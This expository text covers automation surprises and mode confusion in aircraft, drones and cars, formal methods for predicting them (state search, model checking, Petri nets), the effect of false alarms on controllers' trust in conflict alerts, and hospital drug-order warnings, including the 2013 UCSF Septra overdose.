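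At San Francisco, the autothrottle met its specification while the aircraft slowed to 110 knots with its engines at idle, which nobody at Boeing, at Asiana or in the cockpit wanted. Hold mode left the thrust levers to the pilot, as intended, but it also defeated the autothrottle's protection against low speed. The FAA, which had certified the aircraft, eventually classed the insufficient protection as part of an "unsafe condition". The question of what a certified design assumes about pilots became much more serious after the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

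This limits what "correct" can mean. By the standard of the table in the first section, the Asiana crew's belief that their autothrottle was working properly counts as warranted trust, even though they relied on a protection it did not offer in that mode.

The two cases also need different remedies. A message such as "below path, levelling off" might have been enough in Melbourne, because the captain needed only an explanation. A clearer hold label would have helped at San Francisco, but pilots would still have had to remember an exception that worked against them. Only a design change could remove that exception.

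## Predicting automation surprises from models of the machine and its user

The Asiana crew were caught by an exception in the 777's logic: the autothrottle did not re-engage automatically from hold mode. That exception existed before the accident, and an engineer could in principle have found the mismatch by comparing the aircraft's logic with what pilots believed about it. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to make such comparisons systematic. They describe the machine as a set of states and the events that move it from one state to another, and they describe the operator's understanding of it in the same form. They then apply the same events to both descriptions and look for disagreements, each of which is a possible automation surprise.

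### Two states that look the same

Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do you know what mode you're in?*, start from an incident in Degani's own car. One rainy night, Degani set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour in slow traffic. When the rain stopped, he pressed the accelerator, drove at 60 for about ten miles and forgot about the cruise control. His exit ramp ran downhill, then uphill to a curve that led into a busy intersection, so he took his foot off the pedal to slow down. When the car's speed fell just below 40, the cruise control took over with a jolt. Degani lost control as the car sped into the intersection, which happened to be empty.

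Andre and Degani divide the cruise control system into five levels: off, on with no speed set, keeping a speed in memory after the driver has braked, engaged while the driver overrides it with the accelerator, and holding the set speed. The driver causes every change between levels except one. When an overridden car slows to the set speed, the cruise control starts to hold that speed without any command.

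This car's controls look the same whether the cruise control is only switched on or is engaged but overridden, and no light shows the difference. A driver who lifts a foot from the accelerator therefore can't tell from the dashboard whether the car will keep slowing. Even a driver who understands the cruise control perfectly has to remember whether they pressed a button ten miles earlier. Andre and Degani argue that users should never have to rely on memory in this way. An analyst can check a design for this problem by looking for two states that look the same but respond differently to the same event.

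### A drone and an operator who lacks one state

A simplified version of the barn drone is small enough to work through completely, with three states and four events that matter. A loud alarm sounds when the battery runs low, so the operator always knows about that event.

| Event | Drone en route | Drone holding at boundary | Drone returning |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reaches the closed strip | Changes to holding | Cannot happen | Cannot happen |
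| The operator presses "resume" | No change | No change | No change |
| The operator sends a route around the strip | No change | Changes to en route | No change |
| The battery falls to its reserve | Changes to returning | Changes to returning | No change |

The operator's model contains only the states "en route" and "returning". In that model, the closed strip has no effect, and a drone that is en route keeps moving.

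The drone has three states and the operator's belief has two, which gives six possible combinations. The search starts with the drone en route and the operator believing it is en route, and tries every event from there.

1. "Resume" and a new route change nothing, and a low battery moves both descriptions to "returning". They still agree.
2. Reaching the strip moves the drone to "holding" but leaves the operator's belief at "en route". This is the diverging step.
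3. If the operator now presses "resume", neither description changes. The operator expects the drone to move, and it does not.
4. If the operator happens to send a route around the strip, the drone is en route again and the two agree. A low battery also brings them back together, at "returning". In both cases the operator may never learn that there was a hold.

No other combination can occur, so the search is complete. Mode confusion begins at the second step, and the surprise comes when the operator notices that the drone isn't moving.

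Adding one signal removes the disagreement. Suppose that when the drone stops, a voice announces, "Closed airspace ahead. Holding until you send a new route." The operator now learns about the missing state and what ends it. When the drone reaches the strip, both descriptions move to "holding". They stay there after "resume" and move to "en route" after a new route. A repeat of the analyst's search would find only three possible combinations, and the drone's state matches the operator's belief in all of them.

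That result assumes the operator hears the message. To allow for a missed message, the analyst has to give the second step two possible outcomes: the operator's belief changes to "holding", or it stays at "en route". In the second case, the operator's belief again disagrees with the machine's actual state, as it did in the original story, where the operator never looked at the grey text.

If a label stays on the screen for as long as the drone holds, the operator can correct the mistaken belief at a later glance. The traffic light proposed after Cardigan Bay has the same advantage. The model can show that this correction is possible, but not whether a busy operator will look.

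### Searching every state by computer

A person can check six combinations by hand, but real autopilots have far more. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) applies model checking, a technique computer scientists developed to check hardware and communication protocols. A model checker is a program that works through every state a system can reach and tests a stated rule in each one. If the rule fails, the program prints the sequence of events that led to the failure.

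Rushby's example came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic missions in simulators. One MD-88 crew was cleared to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed a "capture" function that stops the climb there. As the aircraft neared 5,000 feet, the autopilot changed to a mode that levels off smoothly, which disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This put the autopilot back into an ordinary climb, with nothing set to stop it at 5,000 feet. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain remarked, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The only sign of the dangerous combination had been the disappearance of a label from the mode annunciator.

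Rushby described the relevant part of the autopilot in a few short rules and modeled the pilot as believing, plausibly, that once capture is armed, it stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot disarms it. The program checked whether this belief always matched the autopilot's actual readiness to level off. In 0.24 seconds, it found a mismatch through the same sequence of events the crew had experienced.

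The search was more informative when Rushby tried to repair the design. Leveson and Palmer had examined the same autopilot by hand and suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached its target altitude. With their change, the program found a new disagreement that they had not reported. A pilot who pressed the altitude hold button would now disarm capture without expecting to. Rushby corrected that and found another disagreement, involving a second press of the capture button. After one more change, the program checked all seven states the system could reach and found no disagreement. Repairs to real aircraft can also introduce new surprises, as Boeing's update to the 777 autothrottle did, so it is valuable to be able to repeat the whole search within minutes.

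Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose belief about capture could flip at any moment, and added a light that showed whether capture was armed. There were no surprises as long as the pilot checked the light before every action. Like the drone's permanent label, the light helps only if somebody looks at it.

The speed of the search is weak evidence of how hard it is to discover an unknown surprise, because Rushby already knew what had happened to the crew and could choose a belief that would expose it. Rushby also did not know whether the rules matched the real autopilot, and intended only to explain the method. The argument for the method is that test pilots can try only a small fraction of the possible situations, while a program can check all of them in a simplified model. In hardware design, according to Rushby, complete searches of simplified models have generally found more problems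 than partial tests of real hardware.

The method could also show where conversion training needs most care, by comparing the beliefs pilots bring from their old aircraft with the logic of the new one. This would suit pilots like the captain at San Francisco.

### Conflicts as deadlocks

Rushby had to propose what the pilot believed. In *What the heck is it doing?*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais tried to avoid this by inferring the operator's knowledge from events. They used a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places. A transition can move tokens only if every place that feeds it holds a token.

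One token marks the machine's state, and another marks the state the operator has reason to believe it is in, given the commands they have issued and the notices they have received. Both tokens move when the operator knows about a change. If the machine changes state silently, only its own token moves, and any later transition that needs both tokens in the old place can never happen. For the barn drone, "arrive at the barn" needs both tokens at "en route", but the drone's token is now at "holding", so the net is deadlocked.

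The practical advantage of looking for deadlocks is that software can find a permanently blocked transition without any information about what the transition means. Finding conflicts by comparing the meanings of the two states would require someone to list in advance every combination that counts as a contradiction.

Pizziol and colleagues applied the method to a surprise they had not planned. In July 2011 a team from Onera, the French aerospace research centre, was testing the planning software of Ressac, an unmanned helicopter. The helicopter was to fly to waypoints alpha, beta and gamma in turn. It began to rain on the way to alpha, and a safety pilot took manual control to land. The pilot unintentionally flew over alpha, so the software recorded the first leg as complete and moved on to the second. The operators' procedure did not move on, because it registered such updates only during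 automatic flight.

When the rain stopped, the safety pilot handed control back, and the helicopter set off for beta when the operators expected it to go to alpha. According to Pizziol and colleagues, the operators "began to panic" and mistook the behaviour for a failure. Three pilots and about a dozen other team members were working on the flight, and none interpreted the behaviour correctly. They were testing their own system, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for the mistake.

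The conflict shows up in the Petri net when the event that should have updated the operators' procedure can never happen again. Pizziol and colleagues describe two ways to remove it. Designers can prevent the machine from making the change on its own, or have it inform the operator. They regard the second as uncertain because the operator may miss or misread the notice.

### Testing the predictions on pilots

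The same researchers then used the method to predict surprises instead of explaining them afterwards. For *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation* (2014), they designed an autopilot based on several existing ones and searched its Petri net for blocked transitions. They found three and built each into a simulated flight for ten light-aircraft pilots.

The pilots knew that unusual situations would occur. The experimenters had explained the autopilot's logic, asked the pilots to recall it, and made them practise all three situations during an hour of training.

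| What the autopilot did | Why | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Climbed after the pilot had told it to level off | The speed was within 5 knots of the limit, and climbing slows the aircraft | 8 of the 9 pilots who met the conflict flew above their altitude, and said later that they had not noticed |
| Disconnected just before levelling off | A jet stream briefly pushed the aircraft over its speed limit | All 10 noticed, and 7 recovered in time |
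| Levelled off during a descent | The speed limit called for a climb, but the selected altitude was below the aircraft | 1 of the 9 pilots who met the conflict recovered in time |

In the second situation, the alarm for excessive speed suppressed the alarm for the disconnection. The pilots noticed the disconnection anyway because they were watching the altimeter as they approached their altitude. In the first situation, they were busy entering the controller's instructions.

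The third situation produced the clearest case of unwarranted distrust. The autopilot operated according to its rules, but only one pilot reported understanding what it had done, and the others said it had failed.

These results support the method, but the test was easy to pass. Pizziol and colleagues counted their hypothesis as confirmed if some pilots failed to resolve a conflict they had identified with the model. They did not compare these three transitions with others that were harmless according to the model, so the experiment cannot show how many surprises the model would miss. They acknowledge that they cannot guarantee a complete list.

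The model also had a built-in assumption that pilots would not perceive the notices of these changes. That assumption was mostly right for the first conflict and wrong for the second. A blocked transition therefore shows where a surprise is possible, but an experiment is needed to establish how likely it is. The pilots also met the conflicts in a fixed order and under different workloads, so it is hard to say why one was more difficult than another.

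### Sixteen pilots and an impossible descent

Dehais, Peysakhovich and colleagues (2015), in *"Automation Surprise" in Aviation*, studied the third conflict more closely. Sixteen pilots with 55 to 9,000 flying hours wore eye trackers in a moving simulator, as Peysakhovich (2016) describes in *Study of pupil diameter and eye movements to enhance flight safety*. They too had learned and practised the autopilot's unusual behaviours beforehand.

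At 9,000 feet, a controller told each pilot to accelerate to 325 knots and descend to 5,000 feet to avoid another aircraft at the same height. The speed limit was 330 knots. When the aircraft reached 325, one rule made the autopilot switch from descending to climbing, to prevent excessive speed. Another made it level off whenever the vertical speed would take the aircraft away from the selected altitude. Together, the two rules kept the aircraft level in the other aircraft's path. The pilot could resolve the conflict by selecting a lower speed.

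Fourteen of the 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong, but only seven understood the situation and began the correct recovery within 30 seconds, the time available to avoid the other aircraft. They took 18 seconds on average, although the recovery only required turning one knob.

The researchers compared each pilot's eye movements in the first 15 seconds of the conflict with a 15-second period two minutes earlier. During the conflict, the pilots made more rapid eye movements and more very short fixations, of 80 to 120 milliseconds, and fewer long ones. The ratio of rapid movements and short fixations to long fixations was about five times higher. Peysakhovich interprets this as the pilots searching more at the expense of taking in information.

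Unlike the operators in the Toulouse robot experiments, who kept their eyes on the video, the pilots looked around a great deal, but more than half still did not find the explanation in time. A more conspicuous mode label would probably have helped them little, because they already knew that the aircraft was not descending. They needed to know why, and the reason was a combination of two rules.

The size of the eye-movement effect is less certain than it appears from the figures. The researchers first looked for the durations of fixations and eye movements that differed most between the two periods, then tested those durations on the same data, which tends to exaggerate a difference. This procedure does not affect the numbers of pilots who noticed and recovered.

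The Petri-net analysis suggests how a cockpit could give pilots the missing reason. The software records which events triggered a silent mode change, so it can use them to compose an explanation. For the impossible descent, Pizziol and colleagues proposed "Level-off because speed is excessive and vertical speed is inconsistent". Dehais and colleagues later ran a small test of messages that explain the autopilot's behaviour as a conflict occurs. A test that small can show that the idea is workable, but not how many pilots it would help on a busy flight.

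The proposed wording gives only the cause, so a pilot with less than 30 seconds to act has to work out the remedy. "Reduce selected speed to descend" would be shorter and give the remedy. Later experiments with drones and robots have tested explanations more thoroughly.

### Where the models stop working

All these methods need a credible description of the user. Rushby accepts that nobody can read an operator's mental model directly, but argues that a plausible one taken from training materials is good enough for finding designs that are likely to cause errors. Because people forget parts of their training, Rushby suggests removing the rarely used parts from the training model before running the search, citing a proposal by Javaux and Polson that mental models lose those parts. Questionnaires like that of Mauro and colleagues could also provide realistic beliefs, including wrong ones.

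Rushby notes that even with a good model of the pilot's beliefs, the method does not address problems caused by excessive demands on attention or by difficulty in recalling the right mental model. The first of the three autopilot conflicts was largely a problem of attention.

Size is the next difficulty, because every independent on-off setting doubles the number of possible states. Twenty settings give about a million combinations and 30 give about a billion, before the analyst adds the operator's beliefs. Rushby's examples had between seven and 14 states, though similar programs routinely examine tens of millions. Analysts reduce the number of states by leaving out detail, such as by recording whether an aircraft is near its target altitude instead of its exact height. This doesn't always work. Rushby's analysis of the autopilot on another widely used airliner had to include more of the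 aircraft's motion. Analysts can miss a surprise that depends on wind, momentum or remaining battery charge if their model leaves those out.

Controllers that learn from data present a more basic problem, because they may have no short list of modes to write down. Some also respond differently to the same input, so an arrow in a state diagram would have no single destination. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) offers a looser method for these systems. Analysts draw the activities of the person and the machine side by side, mark each point where information passes between them, and ask a standard set of questions about it, including whether the output changes when the same input is repeated, whether a small change in the input causes a large change in the output, and whether the system reports how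 confident it is.

Larwood and colleagues use the example of an imaginary AI system that recommends a new landing order to air traffic controllers when an aircraft makes an unplanned request to land. The system could fail by repeatedly changing its recommendation, or by giving one that the controller cannot understand in the time available. In their analysis, a controller who repeatedly cannot understand the advice may start to ignore it, or may follow it without understanding it.

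Analysts can use the method before anyone has built the system, and they do not need a list of modes. However, it lacks the main strength of model checking, which is that a model checker covers every case in its model and returns an exact sequence of events. These questions depend on what the analysts think of. Larwood and colleagues say that their list is not exhaustive, and they illustrate the method without testing whether it predicts real failures.

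Analysts can sometimes use the older methods on a system with a learned controller. They could describe a separate rule-checking program such as COMPACT as states and transitions, even if the software that planned the drone's route had learned its behaviour from data. The search could find the points where a rule stops the drone and the operator has no way of knowing why, though it would not predict which route the drone would choose.

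## Air traffic conflict alerts: what false alarms do to trust in warnings

Designers can search a machine's states to find where an operator needs an alert, but the search does not show whether the operator will believe the alert. That depends partly on how often earlier alerts were wrong. Air traffic control is a good place to study this because many of its alerts are wrong and its computers record each alert along with what the aircraft did before and after it.

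A conflict alert warns an air traffic controller that two aircraft are about to lose separation, the minimum distance controllers keep between them. In 2006, FAA managers asked for a study of safety alerts after a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna. In both cases, the controllers seemed not to have seen, heard or properly answered an alert. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, note that the NTSB had reached similar conclusions in 11 accident investigations since 2002. One suspected cause was the cry-wolf effect, which here means that controllers respond late or not at all to true alerts after many false ones.

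### Why the alerts come early

The alert software uses each aircraft's current position, speed and heading to project its path a set time ahead. The alert goes off if the projected paths bring two aircraft closer than the minimum separation. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) reports that in US centres that handle traffic between airports, the software projects paths about two to three minutes ahead.

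A controller needs much of that time. The controller has to turn to the right part of the screen, read the altitudes, decide what to do and call a pilot. The pilot then has to acknowledge the instruction and carry it out, and the aircraft takes time to turn. The radio exchange alone takes about 11 seconds on average.

But a lot can change in two minutes. Allendoerfer and colleagues describe two aircraft flying towards the same point from opposite directions. One is due to turn 20 degrees left in 12 seconds, which will remove the conflict. The software they describe gives an alert anyway because it does not use the flight plan. A shorter look-ahead time would prevent many such alerts, but more true alerts would come too late.

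Designers also set the threshold low because failing to warn of a collision is far worse than prompting a needless glance at the screen. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the "fail-safe approach" and attributes the large number of false alarms in almost all safety-related workplaces to it.

### How likely an alert is to be true

The chance that an alert is true depends on three quantities. The base rate, *p*, is the share of checks in which a danger is present. The hit rate, *h*, is the share of dangers that set off an alert, and the false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of safe checks that set one off. True alerts then make up *p* × *h* of all checks, and false ones make up (1 − *p*) × *f*. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts gives a form of Bayes' theorem:

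chance that an alert is true = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

A hypothetical alert system detects 99% of dangers and gives a false alarm in 1% of safe checks. If danger is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, then 100,000 checks include 100 with a danger and 99,900 without. The system gives 99 true alerts and 999 false alarms, so only about 9% of its 1,098 alerts are true.

| Illustrative system | Chance that an alert is true |
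|---|---|
| As described | 9.0% |
| It detects every danger | 9.1% |
| Its false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.1% | 49.8% |
| A danger is present in 1 of 100 checks | 50.0% |

Better detection hardly helps, because the false alarms come from the huge number of checks on safe situations. Designers can partly control the last row. Allendoerfer and colleagues cite a review of car collision warnings by Zabyshny and Ragland, who propose warning about a more common event, such as a loss of separation instead of a collision. More of the alerts would then be true, though each would be about something less serious.

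When the same system is silent, danger is very unlikely. In 100,000 checks, it is silent 98,902 times and misses one danger, so the chance of danger during silence is about 1 in 99,000. An operator who understood these figures would relax while the system was silent and check for a real danger when an alert sounded.

### From a surprise to a fault

The same reasoning applies to a machine's odd behaviour, which an operator may treat as a sign that something has broken. Suppose, again for illustration, that in 100 drone missions a fault causes odd behaviour in two and a constraint causes it in six. Faults then explain two of the eight cases, or a quarter.

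An operator who does not know that constraints can act on the drone omits the six from the sum. If faults are the only cause the operator can think of, the chance of a fault comes to 2 out of 2, or 100%. An operator who allows for some unknown cause in one mission in 1,000 still gets 2 out of 2.1, or about 95%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the operator has left out constraints as a cause, and advice to be more careful would not tell them about it.

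An operator who knows about constraints may still mistake them for faults after missing policy alerts. Suppose six surprises come from constraints and two from faults. Every constraint comes with an alert, but the operator notices only three of the alerts. Of the five surprises without a noticed alert, two, or 40%, are faults. An operator who is confident of noticing every alert will attribute all five to faults, reasoning that a constraint would have come with an alert.

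Even at 25%, checking for a fault first can make sense if a fault could bring the drone down. But it is a mistake to conclude that the cause is a fault without considering a constraint.

Operators can also misjudge an alert they do notice. Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2020), in *ATC Signaling Systems*, give the example of a smoke detector that goes off when a toaster burns bread. The detector has worked correctly, but people call this a false alarm because they think of the detector as a fire alarm. Similarly, an operator who mistakes a policy alert for a fault warning will find nothing broken, count the alert as false and probably trust the next one less.

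### Compliance and reliance

Operators show trust in an alert in two ways, which Meyer named compliance and reliance in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance means acting when the alert sounds, and reliance means calmly getting on with other work when it is silent. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, because they make the sound less informative, and misses should reduce only reliance.

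Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students had to work out whether the gauge's value had left a safe range, which changed every 30 seconds. One group had no help. For the others, a recorded voice announced failures, either perfectly or with many errors of one kind. Over 80 trials, half of which contained a failure, one group's aid gave 32 false alarms and no misses, while another's missed 32 failures and gave no false alarms. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

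| Group | Average response time on the trials where a perfect aid, or their own, gave a true alarm |
|---|---|
| Perfect aid | 0.41 seconds |
| Aid that missed failures | 0.37 seconds |
| No aid, on comparable trials | 0.91 seconds |
| Aid that gave false alarms | 1.69 seconds |

Misses did not reduce compliance. Students whose aid often missed failures still responded at once to its alerts, because those alerts were always correct. They relied much less on the absence of an alert, and caught 95% of the failures the aid missed. False alarms slowed responses to true alarms, as expected, probably because the students checked the gauge first.

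The false alarms also reduced reliance. That group's aid never missed a failure, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge until the voice spoke. Instead, their joystick control during the silent periods was worse than that of students with a perfect aid or no aid. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and so damage trust in the whole system. Alternatively, the extra alerts may have disrupted the students' attention, or the students may have been checking the gauge in advance to prepare for the next alert. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

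Each group had only about eight students, and an aid that is wrong in 40% of trials is an extreme case. However, an experiment closer to operating a drone points to the same conclusion. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked people's eyes during simulated missions. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew attention towards the system gauges and away from other tasks.

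Other results differ. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots steered while a cockpit display warned them of other aircraft. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied with alerts less but steered better, as would be expected if they felt safer assuming that no alert meant no conflict. In driving research, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes participants who ignored warning sounds whether or not the sounds were mostly reliable. It also cites simulator studies in which compliance stayed about the same as the false-alarm rate varied.

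### What 495 real alerts showed

Students in a laboratory have little experience and little at stake. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for the cry-wolf effect among working controllers and expected to find it. They analysed aircraft tracks around 495 conflict alerts and judged 45% of the alerts false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58%. A conference paper on the research, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, gives slightly different totals and reports five facilities.

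Wickens and colleagues found that the centres with the most false alarms had more unanswered alerts, but leaving a false alert unanswered is usually correct. If false alarms had taught controllers to ignore alerts, those centres should also have had more unanswered true alerts or slower responses, and the researchers found no evidence of either. Controllers also often changed an aircraft's course before the alert went off. The researchers concluded that the high false-alarm rate did not appear to cause cry-wolf behaviour, and that the alert software needed no substantial change.

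Five facilities are too few to rule out a modest effect, especially as they may differ in traffic and staffing. The result is also harder to interpret because controllers anticipate conflicts. An alert matters most when the controller has overlooked a conflict. If the controller has already turned one of the aircraft, the track looks the same whether the controller then heeds or ignores the alert.

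### Why controllers may resist the cry-wolf effect

Controllers can often judge an alert at a glance, because the radar screen shows them both aircraft independently of the alert and watching for conflicts is their main job. Dixon's students had to interrupt another task and do mental arithmetic to check one.

Many false alarms are also fairly harmless. They tend to involve aircraft that really are converging, so the controller can see why the alert went off, and a second look at the pair is usually worthwhile. Ruskin and colleagues report that Wickens's team suggested false alarms may sometimes even improve controllers' situation awareness. Ruskin and colleagues themselves credit the result to controllers' professionalism and constant engagement with the task. FAA procedures also require a controller to evaluate the reason for a conflict alert "without delay".

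One of Wickens's findings fits the first explanation. When the geometry of a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers relied more on the absence of an alert but complied less with the alerts they received. They seem to have handled alerts best when they could check them against their own picture of the traffic. A drone operator near an invisible airspace boundary has no such picture unless the display provides one, so the controllers' resistance to the effects of false alarms may not carry over to policy alerts.

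### The case for worrying anyway

Allendoerfer and colleagues had drawn a gloomier conclusion from similar evidence two years earlier. Wickens had commented on their data analyses, so the two studies are not entirely independent. Allendoerfer's team compared 607 conflict alerts with recordings of controllers' conversations. In the centres handling traffic between airports, controllers did not respond to 62% of the alerts. Across all facilities, 67% of controllers' responses to an aircraft's situation came before the alert. Combining these figures, the researchers estimated that up to 87% of conflict alerts in the centres gave controllers no useful information.

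The estimates of 45% and 87% are compatible because the lower one counts alerts about conflicts that were not real, while the higher one also includes correct alerts that a controller did not need. Allendoerfer's team called only the 62% unnecessary in a 2008 conference paper, *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*.

The 2007 report warns that so many nuisance alerts may make controllers less sensitive to real ones. It acknowledges that its own data do not show this, and bases the warning on research in other fields, including hospitals (the next section covers clinicians' overrides of alerts). None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the report's larger sample led to an operational error, meaning a controller's failure to keep aircraft properly separated. However, a sample of that size with no failures is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1 in 500, and the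 accidents that worried the NTSB could result from a much rarer failure.

False alarms can also do harm without any cry-wolf effect. Ruskin and colleagues write that frequent interruptions can make a controller forget an action planned for later. They cite an experiment by Rovira and Parasuraman in which both false alarms and misses seriously impaired controllers' performance. At one US facility, accident investigators found the speaker for low-altitude warnings muffled with paper and masking tape, so even a controller who would have believed a warning could have missed it.

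### How accurate is accurate enough?

Rein and colleagues combined 12 studies that compared people working with and without an imperfect aid to estimate how accurate an aid must be to help. Aids tended to improve performance if they were correct more than about 65% of the time, although the plausible range for that threshold was 39% to 72%. They found no reliable link between performance and either the false-alarm rate or the share of alerts that were true, but the studies were too few and too varied to show that false alarms are unimportant.

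The threshold is also difficult to apply to rare dangers, because overall accuracy includes every time the system correctly gave no alert. The invented system, whose alerts have a 9% chance of being true, is correct in 99% of its checks. Rein and colleagues had this problem with Conflict Probe, a tool that looks up to 20 minutes ahead. It passed the 65% threshold when they counted a large set of correct non-alerts and failed when they counted none. Allendoerfer and colleagues had overlooked the difference between overall accuracy and the share of alerts that are true when they compared their finding that over 80% of alerts were unnecessary with a similar threshold of 70%.

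A more recent field study, *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024), found a much higher false-alarm rate. Three experienced controllers reviewed all 315 short-term conflict alerts recorded in a West African airspace between January and November 2023 and judged 313 of them (99.4%) false. None of the 315 led to an incident.

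In a survey of 26 controllers, 19 said the false alarms increased their workload and ten said they reduced their situation awareness. Nineteen said they analysed an alert before acknowledging it, but seven said they suppressed the alerts because there were so many. The system had given fewer than one alert a day, so the proportion of false alarms may have bothered these controllers more than the number. This suppression is closer to cry-wolf behaviour than anything in the US data, but it is self-reported, and two true alerts are too few to show how controllers respond to real conflicts. Diack and colleagues suggest that controllers stayed safe partly by using other, more reliable alerts to anticipate conflicts.

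### Fewer false alarms without more misses

The researchers disagree about how much to change. Wickens and colleagues would mainly improve alerts for conflicts that are hard to visualise. Allendoerfer and colleagues want the FAA to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority. They suggest a "snooze" function that would let a controller silence an alert until the situation became more urgent. They also suggest making alerts more conspicuous as the danger grows. But they advise against making alerts more noticeable without also reducing nuisance alerts, because controllers who already distrust an alert will only find it more irritating.

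In the West African system, about 82% of the alerts came from a failure to combine radar data with the positions that aircraft broadcast, so the software treated one aircraft as two and warned of a collision between them. Most of the rest involved aircraft that were far enough apart, and some of those arose because controllers closed an aircraft's flight record before it had left their airspace. Correcting the position data would remove most of the false alarms without hiding real conflicts, whereas raising the alert threshold would risk hiding some. A later section explains this difference using measures of sensitivity and bias.

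## Hospital alerts: drug-order warnings and bedside alarms

An air traffic controller can often check a conflict alert by looking at two aircraft on a screen. A doctor may have to search the patient's record or phone a colleague to check a prescription warning, and several more warnings may appear in the meantime.

Hospitals have two main alert systems, which cause different problems. Ordering software shows a pop-up warning about a drug the clinician has just prescribed, and the warning usually stays on the screen until somebody clicks on it. Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a measurement such as heart rate or blood pressure leaves a set range, whether or not anybody is in the room.

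### How often clinicians override drug warnings

Ordering software checks each new prescription against the patient's record and warns of problems such as an excessive dose, an allergy or a dangerous combination of drugs. Clinicians override a warning when they go ahead with the order anyway. In *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, Robert Wachter reports that doctors at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where Wachter was a senior physician, received 30,000 pop-up alerts a month and pharmacists received 160,000.

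Clinicians override most drug-order warnings. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite a 2006 review that put the override rate at 49 to 96%, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes rates that can exceed 90%. In Ancker's own data from primary care clinics, clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of warnings about allergies and drug combinations.

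Drug-order warnings seem to improve prescribing. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, 58 of which found better prescribing. Eleven studies also measured patient outcomes, and seven of those found an improvement, such as fewer falls or a shorter hospital stay. The true effect is probably smaller than these counts suggest, because most of the studies had weak designs. Eight of the 13 randomised trials found better prescribing, compared with 50 of the 56 other studies.

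Prescribing can improve even when doctors override most warnings. A doctor who overrides 95 warnings out of 100 may still correct five mistakes that would otherwise have reached a patient.

### The 2013 overdose in San Francisco

In 2013, a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease entered UCSF's Benioff Children's Hospital for a routine colonoscopy, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). He normally took one tablet of the antibiotic Septra twice a day, but that evening he swallowed 38½. Most published accounts rely on Wachter, who interviewed the staff involved and wrote the book *The Digital Doctor* in response to the error.

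The ordering screen accepted doses either as a total in milligrams or in milligrams per kilogram, which the software multiplied by the patient's weight. Milligrams per kilogram was the default for children under 40 kilograms, according to EyeWorld (2017), a magazine for eye surgeons.

Salber explains in *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT* how the error arose. A pharmacist asked the doctor who wrote the first order to change the dose to 160 milligrams, the amount in one tablet. The screen had kept the first order's unit, milligrams per kilogram, so when the doctor typed 160, the software ordered 160 milligrams for every kilogram of the boy's weight. The total of 38½ tablets implies that he weighed about 38.5 kilograms and that the dose was about 6,160 milligrams.

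This was mode confusion, much like that of the pilots whose display accepted either a vertical speed or an angle of descent. The overdose came from a wrong unit, although The Hospitalist attributes it to one wrong number. The number was right, which made the error harder to spot. In *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, Seegert (2015) reports from a talk by Wachter that the staff saw the figure they expected and missed the unit beside it.

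The order then passed five further points at which somebody or something might have stopped it.

| Point | What happened | Why the order went through |
|---|---|---|
| Warning to the doctor | It reported an overdose, and the doctor clicked it away | Warnings were frequent, and serious ones did not stand out from minor ones |
| Warning to the pharmacist | The pharmacist clicked it away | The pharmacist was handling many other warnings in a cramped room shared with three colleagues |
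| Dispensing robot | It packed the tablets | It filled orders without judging them |
| Nurse | She thought the order was odd but gave the tablets | She was on an unfamiliar ward, did not want to look foolish, and knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had approved the order |
| Barcode scanner | It confirmed the tablets | It checked them against the order |

Both warnings were correct, and they appeared on the screens of the doctor and pharmacist, who could have stopped the order. Their clicks don't show whether they disbelieved the warnings or never took them in, but alert fatigue could plausibly explain either.

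It does not explain the later steps. In Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), Wachter suggests that a technician pouring tablets from a jar would probably have stopped halfway and asked the pharmacist about them. The $7 million robot had replaced that technician. The nurse mistakenly trusted the barcode scanner to tell her whether the dose was right. It was designed to check that she gave what the doctor and pharmacist had approved, so it was working as designed when she scanned the first tablet and it called for 38 more.

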